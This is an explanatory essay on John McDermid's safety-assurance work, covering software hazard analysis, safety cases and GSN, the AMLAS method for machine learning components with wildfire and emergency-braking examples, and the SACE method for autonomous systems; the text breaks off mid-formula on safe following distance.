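# John McDermid on safety assurance for machine learning and autonomous systems

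## McDermid's career and the safety case method

John McDermid is a professor at the University of York in England who works on the safety of systems that depend on software, such as aircraft, medical devices, cars and ships. Since the early 2000s, he has also worked on systems that use artificial intelligence. His field is assurance, which means both justified confidence that a system has a stated property, in this case safety, and the work needed to justify that confidence. He and his colleagues have spent decades on one method of assurance, the safety case, in which the people who build or run a system write down an argument that it is safe, attach their evidence and let others challenge it.

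In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), McDermid says he started about forty years ago. He applied static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it, to a 5,000-line program, and at about the same time he investigated the fatal failure of a computer-controlled medical device. According to IChemE's *Professor John A McDermid OBE FREng*, he became Professor of Software Engineering at York in 1987 and Lloyd's Register Foundation Chair of Safety in January 2024. He became a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2002 and received an OBE in 2010. From January 2018 he led the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which produced AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. The University of York's *Seeking safety in autonomous systems* describes it as a £12 million programme. He now directs its successor, the Centre for Assuring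 Autonomy, which is funded until 2028 according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*.

Much of this work grew out of contact with industry and government. The University of York's *Our team* dates McDermid's first work on AI to the early 2000s, on neural networks for controlling Rolls-Royce engines and adaptive flight control for NASA. It also credits him with almost 500 papers and books and around 40 doctoral students. He was the lead author of Defence Standard 00-056, the British military's standard for safety management, according to the University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, and he sat on the board of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Colleagues applied the methods in other fields. Tim Kelly, who came to York as a research student in 1994, drafted the material on safety cases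 in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronics and software. Ibrahim Habli, who had worked at the Rolls-Royce University Technology Centre in Systems and Software Engineering, took safety cases into the National Health Service. After his doctorate at York, Simon Burton spent decades at firms including DaimlerChrysler and Bosch and led the writing of an international standard on AI in road vehicles before returning to the university.

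### Finding hazards in software

McDermid (2002) explains in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis* that software cannot be safe or unsafe in itself, because it is not toxic and stores no energy. The harm comes from whatever the software controls, so the analysis has to begin there.

A syringe pump slowly pushes a plunger so that a drug enters a patient's vein at a steady rate. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a pump set to the wrong dosage rate. A failure mode is a way a part can fail. The pump's motor, for example, can jam or run too fast. If the failure of one part can cause the hazard by itself, that part is a single point of failure, and engineers usually add a second part to back up or check the first. This does not help when both parts fail in the same way at the same time, which is called a common mode failure. Pumfrey (1999), in the York doctoral thesis *The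 Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, lists shared design flaws, bad maintenance, heat and fire as typical causes. Many analysis methods assume that parts fail independently, so engineers have to search for common mode failures separately throughout development. A safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, to control a hazard.

The chemical industry developed HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, to find hazards. A team goes through the design of a plant and asks of each flow what would happen if it were too large or too small, or came early or late. These prompts, called guide words, lead people to consider deviations they would not otherwise think of. Software also has flows, of data and commands between its parts, and McDermid and David Pumfrey adapted the guide words to software design in a 1994 paper. In his thesis, Pumfrey developed the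 idea into a full method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which he refined through case studies and industrial trials. The SHARD guide words are omission, commission (something happens that should not), early, late and wrong value.

Applied to one flow inside an imaginary syringe pump, the speed command that goes from the calculating software to the motor, the guide words give this:

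| Guide word | What happens to the command | What happens at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No command arrives | The plunger stops and the patient gets no drug |
| Commission | A command arrives though nobody pressed start | The patient gets a drug at a time when nobody ordered it |
| Early | The command arrives before the nurse has entered the new rate | The pump runs at the last patient's rate |
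| Late | The command to stop arrives minutes after the nurse pressed stop | The patient gets an extra dose |
| Wrong value | The command sets too high a speed | The patient gets an overdose |

Wrong value deserves a closer look. The pump controls only the speed of the plunger, *v*, while the patient receives a volume per hour, *Q*, that also depends on the inner diameter of the syringe, *d*:

*Q* = (π*d*²/4) × *v*

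Suppose a doctor orders 5 millilitres an hour and the pump is set for a syringe 20 millimetres wide. The software calculates a plunger speed of 15.9 millimetres an hour, but the nurse has fitted a syringe 28 millimetres wide. The plunger moves at the calculated speed, and the patient gets 9.8 millilitres an hour, nearly double the ordered dose.

The designers may have added a monitor that calculates the delivered volume from the plunger's travel and sounds an alarm when it is too high. If the monitor uses the same stored diameter, it also calculates 5 millilitres an hour, and no alarm sounds. This is a common mode failure, and it happens without any part of the pump breaking. A suitable safety requirement would be that the pump shall measure the syringe with a separate sensor and shall not start unless the measurement matches the stored setting.

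Other remedies are possible, and Pumfrey ranks them in the order engineers should prefer. The best is to eliminate the hazard, for example with a pump that physically accepts only one size of syringe. The second is to make the hazard less likely or its effects milder, as the sensor does. Warnings come third, and procedures, such as telling nurses to check the syringe twice, come last.

Another technique in Pumfrey's survey, the Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation (FPTN), traces how failures move between components. For each component, the engineer records which failures it creates, passes on, transforms into another kind, or stops. In the pump, the calculation passes on a wrong diameter as a wrong speed. The sensor check transforms a wrong value into an omission, because the pump then does not start. For a painkiller, that is safer. For a drug that maintains a patient's blood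 pressure, an interruption may be as dangerous as an overdose, so the omission needs its own safety requirement, perhaps a loud alarm and a spare pump.

These methods are inexact. McDermid's 2002 paper calls the guide-word type of analysis "judgemental and error prone" and cites an estimate that typical analyses find only 80% of hazards. He hoped that model checking, in which a computer explores every state allowed by a formal description of the system, would catch more, but the number of states explodes once the description includes failures as well as intended behaviour. On where the danger lies, Pumfrey cites a 1994 survey by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who estimated that computer-related accidents had killed 1,100 people, give or take 1,000, by the end of 1992. MacKenzie attributed 92% of the deaths to failures in the interaction between people and computers and only 3% to software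 failures. Pumfrey warns that the data were too poor for firm statistics, but a nurse using the wrong syringe seems a more typical case than a programming error.

### The safety case and its notation

A safety case argues step by step, from evidence, that people can accept a system as safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. It gives a reason for using the pump, which hazard lists and test reports do not provide by themselves. The argument is for acceptable safety because no system is absolutely safe. The usual British test is that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be out of all proportion to the benefit.

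According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, engineers used to write these arguments almost entirely as narrative text, which readers found hard to follow. GSN draws the argument as a diagram instead. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional body, defines six main elements. The syringe pump can show what each is for.

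The top element is a goal, which in GSN means a claim: "The syringe pump is acceptably safe for giving painkillers to adults on a hospital ward." A context element beside it specifies the drugs, the syringes and the nurses' training. The argument doesn't apply to a relative who runs the pump at home, because that use is outside the context. A strategy below the goal explains how the claim divides into smaller ones, in this case "Argue over each identified hazard." The strategy rests on the assumption that the analysis has found every credible hazard.

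The smaller claims come next, including "A syringe of the wrong size cannot cause an overdose." That claim divides into two more, that the sensor detects a mismatch and that the pump will not start after the sensor detects one. The lowest level contains references to evidence, which GSN calls solutions. These are a bench test of the sensor with every syringe the hospital buys and an analysis of the code that starts the motor. Where a reader may wonder why the engineer chose an approach, a justification element gives the reason, for example why a bench test is enough and a trial on patients is unnecessary.

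If real analyses miss a fifth of the hazards, the argument's assumption that all hazards have been found is probably false, and everything below the strategy depends on that assumption. A reviewer might miss it in forty pages of prose, but the diagram puts it in its own oval, marked with the letter A. Making an assumption visible is about as much as a notation can do, and SCSC states explicitly that using GSN does not make an argument true.

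GSN was a group effort that came out of two York research projects in the early 1990s on a software tool called "A Safety Argument Manager". The researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly, but engineers in industry needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with methods for breaking a system's requirements into goals. McDermid published an early paper in 1994 and another with Kelly and a colleague, S. P. Wilson, soon after. These papers established the idea but gave no settled definition, and engineers at Rolls-Royce and elsewhere used the notation inconsistently. Kelly's doctoral work supplied the definition and a step-by-step method. McDermid helped originate GSN and co-wrote several of the papers that developed it, including one with Kelly in 1997 on reusable patterns of argument,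 but Kelly contributed most to the notation's usable form.

In 2000 the defence companies QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked York to extend its safety case method. Aircraft makers were moving to shared computers that run many functions at once, and wanted to certify these systems in modules. Kelly and Iain Bate worked out how to build a safety case from separate modules of argument with defined interfaces between them. The aim was to avoid reopening the entire case whenever one function changed.

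GSN came into wide use. The University of York, citing Adelard, a firm that sells safety case software, reports that 75% of British military aircraft have a safety case in GSN. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance on infusion pumps, which include syringe pumps, also cites Kelly's thesis. York compiled these facts to demonstrate the impact of its research. They are evidence of how widely the notation is used, but not of whether it has prevented accidents.

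### Goals or rules

A regulator who wants safe syringe pumps can prescribe the means, such as requiring every pump to have a sensor that measures the syringe to within half a millimetre. Or the regulator can set a goal, such as requiring that a wrong syringe not lead to a harmful dose, and let the maker choose the means and show that they work. Safety cases suit goal-based standards because someone has to argue that the product meets the goal.

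Britain adopted safety cases after a series of disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which McDermid co-wrote, traces them to the nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. McDermid's 2002 paper instead credits the idea to Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry. By the 2025 account, Cullen's inquiry spread an existing practice to a new industry.

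The argument for setting safety goals rather than prescribing rules is that the people who develop and run a system know best how to make it safe, and that rules become outdated when technology changes quickly. Kelly (2003) adds in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that a safety case makes a firm responsible for the safety of its product, whereas prescriptive codes required only compliance.

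McDermid's complaint about prescriptive standards was narrower and concerned software. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, describe how developers usually justified safety-critical software by pointing to the standard they had followed. Such standards assign software an integrity level and require a stricter process at higher levels, on the premise that a stricter process yields safer software. McDermid's 2002 paper reports a retrospective analysis of about 550,000 lines of code from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Analysts found no noticeable correlation between the software's integrity level and its density of faults. They also initially found around 50 anomalies that might have affected safety, all in code written to the civil aviation standard. The evidence comes from one aircraft and fault counts don't measure danger, but the result casts some doubt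 on standards justified mainly by their process. McDermid wanted developers to show instead that the software meets the safety requirements from the hazard analysis, and admitted that this was "far from current practice".

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all at York, treat as credible the view of the software engineer Alan Wassyng and colleagues that effort is better spent on highly prescriptive standards, each written for one kind of product, than on safety cases. Most engineering works this way; a bridge designer does not argue afresh about how to calculate loads. Compliance with a rule is also easier to inspect. Anyone with a gauge can check a half-millimetre tolerance, whereas a safety case needs an assessor who can find flaws in an argument written by people who know the system far better. *Safety Cases* lists this imbalance of skills among the method's known weaknesses.

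Few regimes rely purely on goals or purely on rules. Goals come with guidance on accepted ways to meet them, and rules come with exceptions. Little research has compared the two approaches directly. For a syringe pump, whose failures engineers have studied for years, a good set of rules may well be enough. The case for goals is stronger where nobody yet knows what rule to write. In the 2025 interview, McDermid gives the example of re-routing Atlantic air traffic on 11 September 2001, when people improvised without a plan or precedent. The developer of an autonomous system has to explain what the system would do in their place, and no set of rules could cover every such situation in advance.

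### Do safety cases work?

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan after an explosion on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 became the standard warning about the method, because it showed how a safety case can decay into a paper exercise that does little for safety. Haddon-Cave did not blame the notation, GSN, which he called "a useful structured way of presenting a complex safety argument". York's technical answer was to add a separate argument about confidence. For the pump, the claim that bench tests show the sensor works would come with reasons for trusting the tests, such as who ran them, on which syringes, and how closely the bench resembles a ward. This also adds paperwork. Habli and colleagues put more weight on attitude, and hold that a safety case is a way of thinking about safety, which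 the document only records. That is a fair description of good practice but a weaker defence of the method, since almost any method does well when people apply it in the right spirit.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection, which is confirmation bias. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and pass over evidence that it is not. On this view, safety cases can do harm even if they cost nothing, because they draw attention away from finding ways the system could hurt someone. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think some criticisms of the method, such as the charge that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, rest on false premises, but they accept that the worry about bias is credible. The 2021 version of the GSN standard partly addresses it with symbols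 for counter-arguments, so that a reviewer of the pump could attach the challenge "dried cleaning gel may blind the sensor" to the claim it threatens. The symbols help only if somebody uses them, and a manufacturer with a launch date has little incentive to write down the best objection to its own product.

Two studies with links to NASA, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017 and Patrick Graydon in 2020, examined what proponents say safety cases achieve. Rinehart and colleagues drew on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own work, and the literature contained very little systematic testing. Graydon broke the broad claims down into testable hypotheses, for instance that one form of argument gives a particular reader more of a particular benefit than an alternative does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins agree that the evidence is weak, calling the evidence base "poor"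 and warning that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy".

They reply that nobody has shown most other safety activities to be effective either. Companies keep their safety cases private, and no manager will pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. They also think Graydon's hypotheses leave out too much, because the effect of a safety case depends on the kind of system and on the organisation that builds it. They propose watching engineers at work, setting out rival accounts of how a safety case changes what people do, including some unflattering ones, and seeing which fits best.

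McDermid did not co-write that paper, but he did co-write the 2025 one. In it, he and his colleagues repeat the point about missing evidence and concede that industries adopt safety cases on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence of their utility". Face validity means that the method looks sensible to the people who use it. This concession does not weaken the evidence inside any one safety case. If bench tests show that the pump rejects the wrong syringe, that result holds whether or not the method is useful. But a hospital regulator still has no data on whether an engineer would prevent more harm by spending weeks testing the pump instead of arguing that it is safe.

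## Assuring a machine learning component with AMLAS

A safety engineer can trace the syringe pump's overdose to one stored diameter and one line of arithmetic, but a trained neural network contains no such line. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) list three assumptions of ordinary software assurance that fail for machine learning: that developers break requirements down step by step until they reach code, that people can read the result, and that standard measures of test coverage show whether testing was sufficient.

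York's response is AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. McDermid directed the programme that produced it, but six colleagues wrote it: Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli. The first version is Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The same six revised it for a journal in Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. McDermid was lead author of McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), *The Safety of Autonomy*, which sets out AMLAS as one part of a larger framework for autonomous systems.

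AMLAS applies to an ML component, meaning a trained model and the hardware and software it runs on. Developers work through six stages, returning to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem in it. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, an argument template that the developers fill in with their own evidence.

| Stage | Starts from | Produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's requirements in the stated environment |
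| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, which experts or simulations then check | The model's requirements keep the intent of the component's |
| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements and three separate data sets | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | Development data and internal test data | A chosen model and a log of the decisions behind it | The developers built the model in a suitable way |
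| 5. Verification | The model and data its developers have not seen | Independent test results, sometimes with mathematical proofs | The model meets each requirement on new inputs |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model and the target system | Integration test results and arrangements for monitoring | The component still meets its requirements in the working system |

### From the system to the model

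Scoping in AMLAS depends on the hazard analysis of the whole system to produce the right requirements, which is the same weak point as in the pump's safety case. A common mistake in scoping is to give the component an easy requirement on the assumption that a person will catch its errors. People who work with automation tend to trust it too much, so they may miss them.

The guidance illustrates the move from system to model with a self-driving car. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The model only draws rectangles, called bounding boxes, on a camera image, so in stage 2 the requirement becomes a limit on the size of these boxes. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. For a person who fills 100 by 40 pixels, the box may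 measure at most 110 by 44.

A model that draws no boxes satisfies that rule. The guidance therefore adds others, such as requiring the model to detect people with at least 93% accuracy, whatever their pose and across the expected range of lighting. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people mean and what they specify a "semantic gap", and most problems in stage 2 arise there. They warn against relying on a single measure because errors differ in their consequences. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

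Their later example fits poorly with this warning. In the 2025 version, a component must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues then combine all three into one score, mean average precision, which must reach 0.90. An average can stay the same while one of the measures in it gets worse, so the developers must also show that reaching 0.90 ensures that all three requirements are met. At ten frames a second, the 1% limit would also permit a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if the rest of the car is designed to wait until a sign is reported in several frames before braking.

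The wildfire detector went through the same translation in a real project, a collaboration between York and Craft Prospect, a satellite company in Glasgow. The plan was for eight small satellites to photograph Oregon while a neural network on board marked any fires. The satellite would then send a text alert of 5 kilobytes ahead of the 20-megabyte image. NASA's existing service, FIRMS, can in the worst case take about 51 hours to report a fire after it becomes visible from space. The project's hazard analysis found two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm that draws crews away from a real one, and led to four system requirements:

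- locate an active fire within 200 metres of its true position;
- inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire's start;
- identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures;
- raise false alerts no more often than FIRMS, which averages 52 a month.

The 3-hour limit did not become a requirement on the model, because meeting it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how fast the alert travels. The 200-metre margin became 6 pixels, which is 180 metres at 30 metres a pixel. The 95% requirement applied to the model for fires above an accepted intensity threshold.

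The last requirement is weaker than it looks, because FIRMS averages 52 false alarms a month across the United States and the developers applied that number to Oregon alone. They also put night-time outside the model's scope, so the component cannot detect a fire that starts after dark until morning, despite the 3-hour rule.

### Data, training and verification

Training data play much of the role that a specification plays in ordinary software, so stage 3 requires developers to state what would make the data relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced, and then to check that they are. Completeness is the hardest to reach. In the guidance's example of a system that reads road signs, 43 kinds of sign, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations, some of which will be missing from the data. Imbalance can go unnoticed, and in the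 data for one DeepMind model for kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men. The way labels are chosen also matters. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled its labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

The wildfire developers trained their model on satellite images of South America from 2018. Nobody had corrected the labels by hand, and the developers knew that intense heat in towns might be wrongly labelled as fire. They accepted a small level of error as normal for a data set of that size.

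In stage 4 the developers train many candidate models, test them on data held back from training, and pick one. The usual failure is overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly on anything else. The wildfire model seemed to have avoided this. On 1,000 internal test tiles, each 48 by 48 pixels, it missed 8 fires and raised no false alarms, which the developers reported as a detection rate of 99.2%. That figure calls for some caution because the developers counted a fire as missed only if the area the model marked and the true area overlapped by less than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they chose that cut-off after analysing the scores. They also divided the misses by all the tiles, so if some tiles held no fire, the true miss rate was higher.

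In the fifth stage, verification, people other than the developers gather realistic cases that might make the model fail. They keep these cases from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass them. For the wildfire model, a team from another organisation chose images of rainforest in New Zealand, farmland in North Dakota, industrial New England, the Canadian prairie and Greater Tokyo. The model failed on every urban image, producing many false detections. It failed on one other image because the marked area did not line up with the fire, and the developers could not explain why.

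Urban land was within the model's scope, so the model had failed a safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that it is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limit on its use. They do not link the failure to the doubtful labels on hot urban surfaces, though that seems the obvious place to look. This is the paper's best evidence for AMLAS, since independent data exposed a fault that had not shown up in a thousand internal tiles. The fire service therefore needs another way to watch towns, where a missed fire would endanger the most people.

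Verifiers can sometimes supplement tests with proof. Existing techniques can prove that a network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by less than some small amount, though they do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof gives little assurance about how the network will perform in rain. The 2025 version suggests simulating fog of increasing density, finding the density at which the model begins to fail, and comparing that with the fog drivers encounter.

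Explanations of a model's output can also be evidence, within limits. Under AMLAS, a model's interpretability counts as a safety requirement only where it affects safety. One example in the guidance is a DeepMind system for eye disease that produces a map of the scan as a step towards its diagnosis. Verifiers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnoses and see whether they understand them. A good result would support the claim that a clinician can check an individual diagnosis, but it would not show how often the system will err on future patients. With an emergency brake, a driver would have no time to read an explanation before the car brakes. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) apply AMLAS to such a brake and identify the assessor of the safety case as the person who needs to understand the model.

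### Deployment

A model that passes every test on the developers' computers may behave differently in the product. The small computer in a car may need a compressed version that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so Paterson and colleagues have developers repeat the verification on the target hardware. The rest of the system must also cope with the remaining errors. The 2021 guidance describes a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames and a car that uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next, causing a common mode failure in the vote.

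The wildfire model had not flown when its developers published, so they tested it on real images of Oregon in a simulation that recreated the satellite's hardware as closely as possible. They had hoped to check its answers against FIRMS, but the two sets of images came from different times, so they judged the detections by eye. Because some pixels were ambiguous, they counted errors in three ways. The generous count found no errors, the moderate count found 4 missed fires and 27 false alarms, and the critical count found 7 missed fires and 96 false alarms, against 921 detections in all.

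On any reading, the model missed fewer than 1% of fires, well within its limit of 5%. The paper describes the limit of 52 false alarms as "marginally missed" on the critical reading, although the count of 96 is nearly double. That limit is also per month, while the counts come from simulated satellite passes. If the moderate result recurred twice in a month, the total would be 54, over the limit. On the moderate reading, roughly 3% of alerts are false, compared with about 1% for FIRMS.

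Deployment has changed more than any other stage between the two versions of AMLAS. The 2021 guidance already required monitoring, for instance of light levels, so that a car whose detector works only by day hands control back to the driver at dusk. The 2025 version adds a log of the assumptions behind the deployment and distinguishes online monitoring, which checks the component while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements still suit the setting. Offline monitoring has already proved useful in trials of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The team noticed that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard nobody had listed at the design stage, and they went back to the hazard analysis in stage 1.

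### Use by outsiders

York staff wrote the wildfire safety case, so it demonstrates AMLAS more than it tests it. Borg's group in Sweden, which included no one who developed AMLAS, provided a better test. Over two years, researchers and engineers from several companies built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car on rural roads, and published its code, data and safety case. Radar detects an object ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not, and a "safety cage" rejects images unlike those in the training data.

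Their hazard analysis found that a false alarm is harder for the driver to handle than a miss. If SMIRK overlooks a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but the driver can do almost nothing if the car brakes hard when nothing is there. Among other requirements, the team set a limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres. They also required that in 99% of five-frame sequences the model miss no pedestrian in more than one frame. A model could meet the first requirement and still fail the second. If it missed 7% of pedestrians in each frame independently, only about 96% of sequences would pass.

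Borg and colleagues completed all six stages and argue that their evidence is sufficient for the simulated system, which they say must never go into a real vehicle. AMLAS requires 34 separate pieces of evidence and argument, and even a braking system with a deliberately narrow purpose needed a large safety case. The simulator had a poor range of non-pedestrian objects, which matters for a system that must not brake for false detections. The team had to train its own members to interpret object detection measures. The formula for choosing the final model contained the crucial trade-offs between kinds of error, so everyone had to agree on it.

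SMIRK shows that outsiders can follow the method. It is weaker evidence that they can use it to set the right targets, because the team adapted most of its requirements from an earlier study that four of the AMLAS authors had co-written, and took the 93% accuracy figure from an example in the guidance. Also, nobody built a second SMIRK without AMLAS for comparison.

The health care sector has also adopted AMLAS, though less independently of its creators. McDermid and colleagues cite a 2022 review of AMLAS for healthcare by Laher and others as an example of their influence on regulation, but Habli co-wrote it. The English National Health Service has since issued *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which developers are meant to consult alongside AMLAS at each stage.

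### How much evidence is enough

AMLAS was designed mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed. One team has used it on a sepsis treatment system that uses reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, but Paterson and colleagues still list reinforcement learning as further work. They also exclude large language models from their main concern. In their 2025 argument for AI safety cases, Habli and colleagues likewise use AMLAS only for models with a specific purpose and make a separate argument for general-purpose models.

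A deeper gap, even for the simplest image classifier, is that AMLAS specifies what kinds of evidence developers should collect but not how much. McDermid and colleagues concede that their approach is "not precise about the level of evidence needed" and note that current standards have the same weakness. They expect worked examples to help people interpret the method.

Statistics gives a rough idea of the amounts involved. Suppose a component fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a single failure is

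(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. An engineer who has seen *n* trials and no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To support a target of one failure in a million, the engineer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 4.7 million in total.

The wildfire model raised no false alarms on 1,000 tiles, which supports a rate below 0.3% per tile. A satellite frame contains about 1,400 tiles, so the result is compatible with four false alarms in every frame. The satellite processes a frame every five seconds, so at four per frame it would reach its monthly limit of 52 false alarms in about a minute. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tiles are too few to show that. If the satellites spent one hour a month over Oregon, the developers would need roughly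 58,000 tiles without a false alarm to show that the model stays within its limit.

Even these numbers are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the trials were independent and resembled actual use. Ten consecutive frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one trial than to ten. The team also deliberately fills the verification data with hard cases, so the failure rate on those data does not estimate the rate on the road. If the developers retrain the model to fix a fault, the earlier trials were of a different model. Testing the model alone will therefore seldom be enough for rare and serious failures, and the safety case has to rely on other parts of the system to catch the model's mistakes.

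## Assuring a whole autonomous system in its setting

If testing a model cannot rule out rare and serious failures, the safety argument has to cover the whole vehicle and the road it drives on. Established methods are not enough for this either. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe gaps in specification, moral responsibility and legal liability. They trace all three to surroundings too complex to describe in full, systems too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. McDermid was part of the group, which also included a Bosch engineer, a hospital doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) examined the same problem of complexity in the regulation of automated driving.

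### Gaps in specification, responsibility and liability

The semantic gap, already a problem for a single model, widens when the specification has to cover a whole job. A driver who meets an obstacle may cross a solid white line to get round it, even where that breaks traffic law, because other drivers expect it and a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision. The designers of a self-driving car have to decide in advance when it may do the same. A model can learn from examples what nobody can write down, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because engineers must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. A network might put the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, though a person would see no difference between the frames.

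The responsibility gap concerns blame. People generally deserve blame for an action only if they had control over it and knew enough about its likely consequences. When a self-driving car injures someone, its designers and passengers may not meet these conditions. Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap during design with reflective equilibrium, a method they take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. Engineers, lawyers and people who know the roads judge particular cases, such as the solid line, compare their judgements with general principles, and revise either until the two agree. This gives designers more control over what they specify, and so more responsibility for it, but does not settle who is to blame for changes after the car is on the road.

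The liability gap concerns compensation. In English law, if an employed courier carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the employer has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. If a delivery robot does the same, the cyclist loses that claim, because a robot is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The cyclist can sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but has to prove a defect. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the robot left its hands, which is a serious obstacle to a claim when the robot keeps learning. Firms therefore have an incentive to replace employees with machines, even if the machines are more dangerous. Burton and colleagues propose treating the machine as if it were an employee, solely to make its user liable. Parliament had already made insurers liable for accidents caused by self-driving cars in 2018, but the law did not cover other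 machines.

### Taking a car through SACE

McDermid models an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. As a car approaches a roundabout, its cameras and radar collect raw signals. Its software interprets them as a cyclist coming from the right, decides to wait, and applies the brakes. The car's new position then changes what the sensors pick up next.

York's method for assuring a whole autonomous system is called SACE. The current version is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which McDermid wrote with six others. The method has eight phases, which developers repeat as the design changes, and it supplements a firm's ordinary safety process.

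The first phase defines the operating context. The developers state what the car does by itself and write an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which the car should work safely. For an imaginary car, these might be the main roads of one city in anything short of very heavy rain. Too little detail in the model hides hazards. For example, a shuttle bus model that lists "people" without separating children from adults misses a difference that matters for safety. Too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Even a good model cannot list every situation on a city street, so the analysis will miss some dangerous ones.

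Context comes first because the hazards depend on it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a factory or in a retirement home, possibly with identical hardware. Among trained factory workers, stopping immediately whenever someone touches the robot may be a sensible precaution. In the home, a resident might be leaning on the robot's arm to get out of a chair, and the same stop could cause a fall.

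In the second phase, the developers look for hazardous scenarios by examining each decision the car makes. At the roundabout it can enter or wait. The analysis compares what is really there with what the car believes is there:

| Cyclist present? | Car believes a cyclist is present? | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wait | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Enter | Probable collision, although the car's picture is correct |
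| Yes | No | Enter | Probable collision, because the car's picture is wrong |
| No | Yes | Wait | Needless stop, and the vehicle behind may hit the car |
| No | No | Enter | Safe |

A better camera might prevent a collision with a cyclist the car failed to detect, but not one caused by a bad decision after the cyclist was detected. York therefore has two analyses that link SACE to AMLAS. Safety Assurance of Understanding (SAUS) uses a modified HAZOP to find errors in the car's understanding of its surroundings, such as missing a cyclist in glare. Safety Assurance of Decision-Making (SADA) assumes that understanding is perfect and looks for decisions that would still be dangerous. Both produce safety requirements, and AMLAS applies wherever a trained model has to meet them.

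The third phase produces a safe operating concept, which says how the car as a whole must behave. One requirement in the guidance is to keep far enough back to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed *v*, the car reacts after time *t* and then slows at rate *a*, and the vehicle in front slows at rate *b*, which is at least as great as *a*. The gap must be at least

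*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *v*²/2*b*

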